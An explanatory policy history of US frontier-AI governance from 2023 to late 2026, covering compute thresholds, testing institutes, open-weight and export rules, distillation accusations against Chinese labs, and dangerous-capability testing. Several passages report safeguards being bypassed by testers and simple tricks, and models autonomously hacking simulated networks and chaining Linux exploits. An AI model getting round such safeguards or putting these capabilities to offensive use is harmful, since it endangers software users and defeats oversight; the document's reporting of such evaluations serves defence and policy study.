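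Late in 2024, OpenAI's o1 and similar models further complicated thresholds based on training computation, because they could use extra computation while answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. The effect has limits, because a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. Counting this computation toward the threshold would also be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model.

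*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They want thresholds to identify models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models' abilities to determine which precautions to require. Compute suits this initial screening because developers know the figure before training, cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets, and cutting compute without changing methods produces a weaker model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear first in such models.

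The reply works for Executive Order 14110, which required only reporting above its threshold. It would be much weaker for a rule that banned or licensed every model trained with more than 10^26 operations and ignored everything below. More recent literature takes a position close to Heim and Koessler's. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that thresholds remain useful for preliminary screening but cannot regulate AI by themselves.

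### Testing institutes in London and Washington

In 2023 Britain became the first country to set up a government body for testing frontier models. It formed a Frontier AI Taskforce that summer and made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The launch coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park, where ten governments, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta endorsed the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023). They planned to test models before and after release, with a role for governments where the potential harm concerned national security.

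The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that sets measurement standards. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported that within about a year it had tested four large language models, run several tests before release, and begun to arrange joint testing with the Americans.

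On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic* (2024), the agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Both companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could share its findings with them but could not block a model's release.

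The two institutes published their first joint result that November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model they had tested, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the release, they had tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, along with the strength of its safeguards, and found that their testers could routinely get around the safeguards.

Companies reporting under the order chose what to test and how. A government institute had the advantage that it could run the same tests on competing models, and its staff could consult people with security clearances about what a real attacker would need.

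Biden extended this work in a National Security Memorandum on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to seek pre-release tests of at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and malicious behaviour by a model acting on its own. Because some tests would reveal secrets, the memorandum gave classified work on hacking to the National Security Agency and work on nuclear and radiological weapons to the Energy Department. It also directed intelligence agencies to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies and pressed the armed forces to adopt frontier models faster.

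### Objections and revocation

The proposed reports would have taken developers little time, though critics of the order objected to the burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little for a company that can pay for a $70 million training run. The number of companies would have grown, however. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The order allowed for this growth by requiring the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly.

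It was less obvious whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because dangerous abilities need less computing over time, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise them, because training runs by smaller companies begin to qualify. The order's figure of 10^26 was above virtually every model in use, which made it a reasonable way to watch the next generation. But models were not known to become dangerous at that point, so the order was open to the charge of arbitrariness. Legislators still copied the number. CSIS traces the high thresholds in later US bills to the order, including the one in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The European Union chose a lower threshold of 10^25.

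The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. This drew a more serious, legal objection from Republican state attorneys general and conservative groups, who argued that Biden was stretching a wartime statute to regulate a commercial technology without asking Congress. The bureau answered that the Act explicitly allows the government to demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It reasoned that makers of missiles, surveillance satellites and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and safe from sabotage. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a senior official,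 Alan Estevez, presented the rule as part of the bureau's long history of surveying defence industries.

That is a good argument for asking how many companies are training large models, but a weaker one for asking every quarter, indefinitely, whether a chatbot can help a terrorist make a pathogen. The bureau tried to justify the second question by arguing that the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such threats. No court ruled on the question.

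Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, which his party's platform called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. He revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, as a note in the U.S. Code records. Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) that told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The reporting rule was still only a proposal. The duty to report foreign training runs lost its legal basis, but the identity checks on cloud customers still rested on an order Trump had issued in 2021. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place because they did not depend on the revoked order.

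The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Because the order covered planned and continuing training, xAI probably had to report the run while it was under way, but the duty had ended by the time the model was released.

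## 2024 and 2025: whether to restrict model weights

Executive Order 14110 made companies report how they guarded their model weights. It also told the Commerce Department to study whether the government should stop companies from publishing them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, collected more than 300 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024.

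### The test of marginal risk

NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, the danger that publishing them adds. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes NTIA as assessing the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI.

Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. Publication adds little risk if a determined person could get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or a hosted chatbot with weak refusals, but much more if hosted chatbots reliably refuse and the library search takes months. NTIA treated benefits the same way, counting an advantage in favor of openness only if closed models could not supply it.

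The answer depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Publishing a model nearly always adds some risk compared with keeping it behind a company's filters, because nobody can monitor the copies, but it adds almost none if people can already download an equally capable model. The first company to publish at a given level of ability therefore creates most of the marginal risk, and later companies can truthfully say that their own releases add little. This makes the test more useful for judging one release than for setting a policy on all of them.

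NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for emerging risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available, because the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The uplift experiments of early 2024 supported this advice, having found little or no benefit to would-be attackers. The clearest harm already happening was sexual imagery of children and non-consenting adults, which people made with open image generators. Those generators were far smaller than frontier language models, so a limit based on training computation would have missed them.

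NTIA recommended that officials gather evidence about what models could do, compare it with warning signs set in advance for each kind of risk, and restrict access if the signs appeared. Waiting for evidence could be dangerous because nobody can recall a published model. NTIA answered that closed models usually reach a new ability first, so officials can see in advance what open models will do later. That works only if the gap between them is long enough for officials to test a closed model, decide what to do and act. Officials also need to know what the closed models can do. The reports required by the 2023 order would have provided some of this information, but President Trump revoked the order less than six months after NTIA published its advice.

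### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had meanwhile decided to control unpublished model weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, it announced the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended chip licensing to most of the world and added an export control on model weights. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the rule the groundwork for expansive controls on frontier models themselves.

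The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's earlier order. It also applied to weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on restricted American chips. Any model whose weights the developer had published was exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since a buyer who was denied one could download a better model. This second exemption made marginal risk a legal test, and the control would cover fewer closed models each time somebody published a stronger open-weight one.

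Under the first exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could, oddly, lawfully post the same file for the whole world. But the export regulations do not apply to published information, and a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model had good commercial reasons to keep it private. The exemption did little to weaken the rule's aim, which was to prevent theft and quiet transfers to a rival.

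Where a company had its headquarters mattered as much as where it kept its computers:

| Group | Examples | Treatment of covered weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies | Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Companies based there could use a licence exception and, under security conditions, keep weights in most of the world |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Switzerland | Local companies needed a licence, though US and allied companies could run models there |
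| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Companies needed a licence and could expect a refusal |

To guard against theft, the bureau required approved operators' data centres to meet at least FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, along with further requirements for buildings and staff. The rule took legal effect immediately, but Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) notes that companies did not have to comply until 15 May. They had a full year to meet some of the security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025).

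The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a customer in Warsaw or Delhi could still use a covered model, because its weights never left the developer's computers. The rule also covered no models at first, because Grok-3, probably the first model above the threshold, came out a month later.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule, promised to formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, and said a replacement would follow. The announcement alone did not repeal the rule, and at the end of 2025 the bureau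 had still not published the notice, so the rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

General restrictions still applied, such as those on embargoed countries and military users. But in practice no rule aimed at frontier model weights was in force, and the government would have to improvise when it next wanted to restrict a model. Gibson Dunn had advised clients in January 2025 that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. That prediction looked wrong in May 2025 but much more accurate a year later.

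### DeepSeek and the long lead

On 20 January 2025, one week after the Diffusion Rule's announcement, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day.

Chip controls and weight controls were both based on the idea that the United States had a long lead to protect. Weight controls could stop a Chinese company from obtaining an American model, but DeepSeek had trained its own. Although chip controls could limit the hardware it trained on, DeepSeek had bought its main chips while they were still legal to sell to China. Because it published its model, others who wanted a reasoning model no longer needed an American supplier.

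The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated DeepSeek and reported that April. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee thought the American lead was probably closer to three months than to the often-cited 18. It also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied from leading US models, and said that the company's model appeared to run on American chips. CyberScoop reports that the committee recommended strengthening export controls while preparing for the possibility that they fail.

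The White House put more emphasis on competing. In January 2025 the government had planned to license the export of model weights, but the White House's AI Action Plan that July urged American companies to publish open models, so that the world would not come to rely on Chinese ones. It did not urge them to publish their very best models. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

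R1 alone was weak evidence that the gap would stay at three months. It was unusually close to the frontier because reasoning models were new and DeepSeek moved faster than most American companies. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results on 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that over the next year and a half, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Then in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one test of web programming. The newsletter Interconnects, which follows open models closely, estimated in *Kimi K3* that the new gap was about three to five months.

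### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days before its release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published a week before NTIA's report, was 71 days behind, and R1 was 130 days behind.

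The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

A gap measured in days may not show how much the leader has improved. The best closed models took 84 days, from June to September, to gain the 14 points between Ergo's score and Kimi's. By early December Kimi was three months behind, but closed models had improved unusually fast in that time, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 31 points higher than Kimi.

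The gap is longer for hacking. Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI compared models on an index built from cybersecurity tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores in *The Epoch Brief* and warn that some rest on only a few tests. The best open-weight model that October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai). It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had since reached 171.

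*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart compiled code. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did as well as closed models four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether it stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

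| Measure | What it covers | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Timing explains part of the difference between the estimates of three months and six or seven. Epoch AI compared models in October, before Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also measured the gap from October, although GLM-5.3 had been public since mid-September, so the gap at release was about a month shorter. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated networks and found it comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which was about five months old when the Kimi weights were published. AISI's *Kimi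 K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap in hacking ability has stayed broadly the same.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public test questions, sometimes unintentionally, so a general index that relies on well-known tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. All of these measures also leave out closed models that companies have not announced, so the best laboratories' true lead is longer by an unknown amount.

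For security, how capable open models have become matters more than how far they lag behind closed ones. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general release. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but others found much the same. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how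 GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

Two House committees said in a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their main example was the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which is only one month shorter than the assumed lead. The committees were right to worry, but the better reason is that a model five months behind can now do serious damage.

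### Distillation and the dispute over copying

American officials increasingly explained the narrow gap by distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces the following quantity:

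loss = − Σ log p(teacher's next token | question and answer so far)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the teacher's answer and falls as the student gives them more probability. A developer that owns the teacher can do better by training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A customer using a hosted model usually sees only the finished text, and so needs more answers to teach the student the same amount.

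Many companies distil their large models into cheaper ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used about 800,000 samples, mostly generated by its R1 model, to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at mathematics. Distillation lets the smaller model's developer avoid paying experts to write examples and repeating the long trial and error through which the larger model learned to reason. No US law forbids distillation as such, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

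The dispute is about Chinese companies copying American models without permission. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China-based groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his argument that copying lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He promised to share intelligence with the companies and look for ways to punish those responsible. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten anyone in China.

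The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that these companies, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, had extracted billions of tokens from American models through proxies called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said it was the core of these companies' strategy.

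The companies can cite that concession to defend the technique, but it doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and broken terms. The claim that copying is the core of their strategy matters more for policy. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a commentator who says such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly lead Washington to treat technological competition with China as a matter of national security.

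The agencies' evidence that copying took place is stronger than their evidence that it was decisive. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" has 12 entries, but only the oldest GPT-4 models on it existed when R1 came out. Two others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but they also say the copying ended in mid-2025, before either of those two models was released. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot launched K3 about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, so that data could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training.

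The amounts of data also suggest that distillation plays a limited role. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the data used in DeepSeek-V3's first stage of training. A developer therefore still needs the chips, data and engineers for a large training run of its own. But the second stage needs far less data, and DeepSeek's 800,000 samples show how much a small, well-chosen set can add. Interconnects credits Kimi K3 to good work on familiar parts of training, such as data, algorithms and practice tasks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how far Chinese developers as a whole rely on distillation. Distillation probably shortened the gap, but nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

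### Restricting only hosted American models

A rule that limits access to hosted American models does not cover a Chinese model that anyone can download. In December 2026 a hacker shut out of the best American services could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI rated equal to an American model from June, on a rented computer where no company would see the requests. An access rule can therefore deny attackers only the abilities that models gained in the last few months. Downloadable models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models they roughly matched.

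Such a rule also burdens people who obey it. A bank or a hospital that loses an American model may replace it with a Chinese one. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as American ones. Cutting off American businesses' access to American services would be counterproductive if the aim is to keep them from depending on China.

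People who still favour restrictions reply that even a gap of a few months is useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Fasano and colleagues say that the limited release of Mythos Preview let trusted organisations find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The gain depends on how quickly those organisations can fix the flaws and distribute the fixes, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help an attacker. It also depends on defenders keeping their access, and a blanket ban on foreign users cuts off defenders too.

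Distillation gives supporters of restricted access another argument. If Chinese developers learn from American models, then limiting who can query a new model should slow the copying and lengthen the American lead. This is plausible for a model that only a few vetted organisations can use, but weaker when similar models stay on general sale. GPT-5.5 scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, and the three security agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5's output by the middle of 2026. A ban by nationality also does little to stop companies that already hide behind proxies and false accounts. Better detection of those accounts would be a more direct remedy, and it is the agencies' first recommendation.

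Chinese companies may also stop publishing their best models. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai held back the model's weights while it finished safety work. The House committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing did so, an American restriction on weights would deny attackers much more than it would now. But the United States doesn't control that decision, and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights after a short delay.

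The US government could try to close the gap by restricting open weights too. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop Amazon from publishing a successor to Ergo and keep American companies from using Kimi, but it could not remove the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded, and those who meant to use it for a crime would be the least likely to delete it.

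## 2025 to spring 2026: dangerous-capability tests and restricted releases

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can choose its customers. In 2025 AI companies began to base that choice on dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. Because of the results, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse that year, and Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026. No US law required the tests or any particular response to a bad result.

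### Testing for help with biological weapons

The simplest biology tests are written exams. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote one about practical problems in virology, and human experts averaged 22.1 percent on it. By the spring of 2025 Anthropic could learn little from it, because even its older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts. An exam also can't show whether an untrained person could use the answers.

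An uplift trial addresses that by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The testers remove the model's safeguards, since they want to know what it could contribute if someone got past them. Specialists then grade everyone's work against the same list of criteria, and the testers compare the averages:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score with the internet alone

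Anthropic ran such a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

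Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one error that the graders counted as critical.

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if uplift was 2.8 or less and significantly higher if it was 5 or more. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but with so few participants this was weak reassurance. At the extremes of the margins in the table, the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 or higher than 6. The trial also could not have shown an uplift of 5, because the control group averaged 25 percent and even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high.

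Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. On a long virology task that it did by itself, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above Anthropic's warning threshold of 0.80. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far fewer than the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the model over three days, thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

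### Safeguards added as a precaution

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its set of protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model but could not rule it out.

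The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check each request and answer in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were close to the forbidden ones. It had a model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report ways around them and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. To protect the model's weights, it required two people to approve sensitive actions and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a file as large as the weights slow to steal.

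OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its executives had warned in June that successors to its o3 model would probably reach the level of biological risk the company calls High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A model at that level could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI promised not to release such a model until it was confident it had reduced the risks enough, according to BGR. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the company's first product rated High. OpenAI admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

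Both companies therefore acted because they could no longer show that a model was safe, even though they had not shown that it was dangerous. This rule is sensible when an attack could kill very many people and the safeguards inconvenience few users, but it also tends to make safeguards permanent. A company that cannot rule out danger from one model is unlikely to rule it out for a more capable successor unless better experiments show that the original worry was mistaken.

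Few companies were running such experiments. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 experiment with GPT-4, which by then provided little evidence about the company's current models.

### From written plans to a laboratory

Carrying out a written plan for a biological weapon takes manual skill that the plan does not provide. Cells die if handled badly, and much of what an experienced biologist knows is hard to put into words. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment with eight people and found no sign that access to an AI model improved their performance. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet,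 so the company began to doubt that a lack of hands-on skill would stop a novice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. A randomly chosen half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

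Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and did so about six days sooner. The models helped less with assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

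Only nine people finished, so the comparison could have missed a considerable effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. Their best estimate was that a language model made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with language models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

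This is the best public evidence on the question, and it suggests that Anthropic's trial of written plans overstated the practical danger. But it is reassuring only about the models of mid-2025. That December, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a DNA-copying procedure 79 times more efficient. The models in the summer experiment had been weakest at that kind of DNA work. Officials also can't learn much from average novices about the few determined people they worry about, who might spend years on the attempt. Five participants completed the core tasks without AI.

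### Breaking into a simulated network

A model can carry out a hacking attack itself, so testing this ability doesn't require volunteers. In the simplest kind of test, called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable program or computer, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

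Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real intrusion requires many steps in the right order, so AISI, the British institute, built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of connected machines. The model starts with access to the network and a goal, and has to work out how to move from one machine to the next until it controls them all. AISI's 32-step corporate network, described earlier, is a cyber range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

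AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, which real attackers must first gain. AISI would not say whether the model could defeat a well-defended network. Its simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and none of the usual defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

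Failing a test proves even less about a model's abilities than passing one. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office computers, so the test showed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Scores were also still rising when the model reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

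In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. In February, the institute had estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November estimate. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the February trend.

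Hacking tests come closer to the feared harm than biology trials do. A model that breaks into a simulated network does much the same work as it would in a real one, but researchers can't let volunteers in a biology trial finish making a weapon. By spring 2026, the evidence that models could help attackers was therefore considerably stronger for hacking than for biology.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

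On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

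The model could also exploit many of the flaws it found. It combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Anthropic says the model did nearly all this work without human guidance. The company published details of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later that it knew about a flaw without revealing the flaw beforehand.

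Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses, and planned to develop them on a less capable Claude model. It also expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and wanted the makers of important software to find and fix its flaws first.

That was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners: the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

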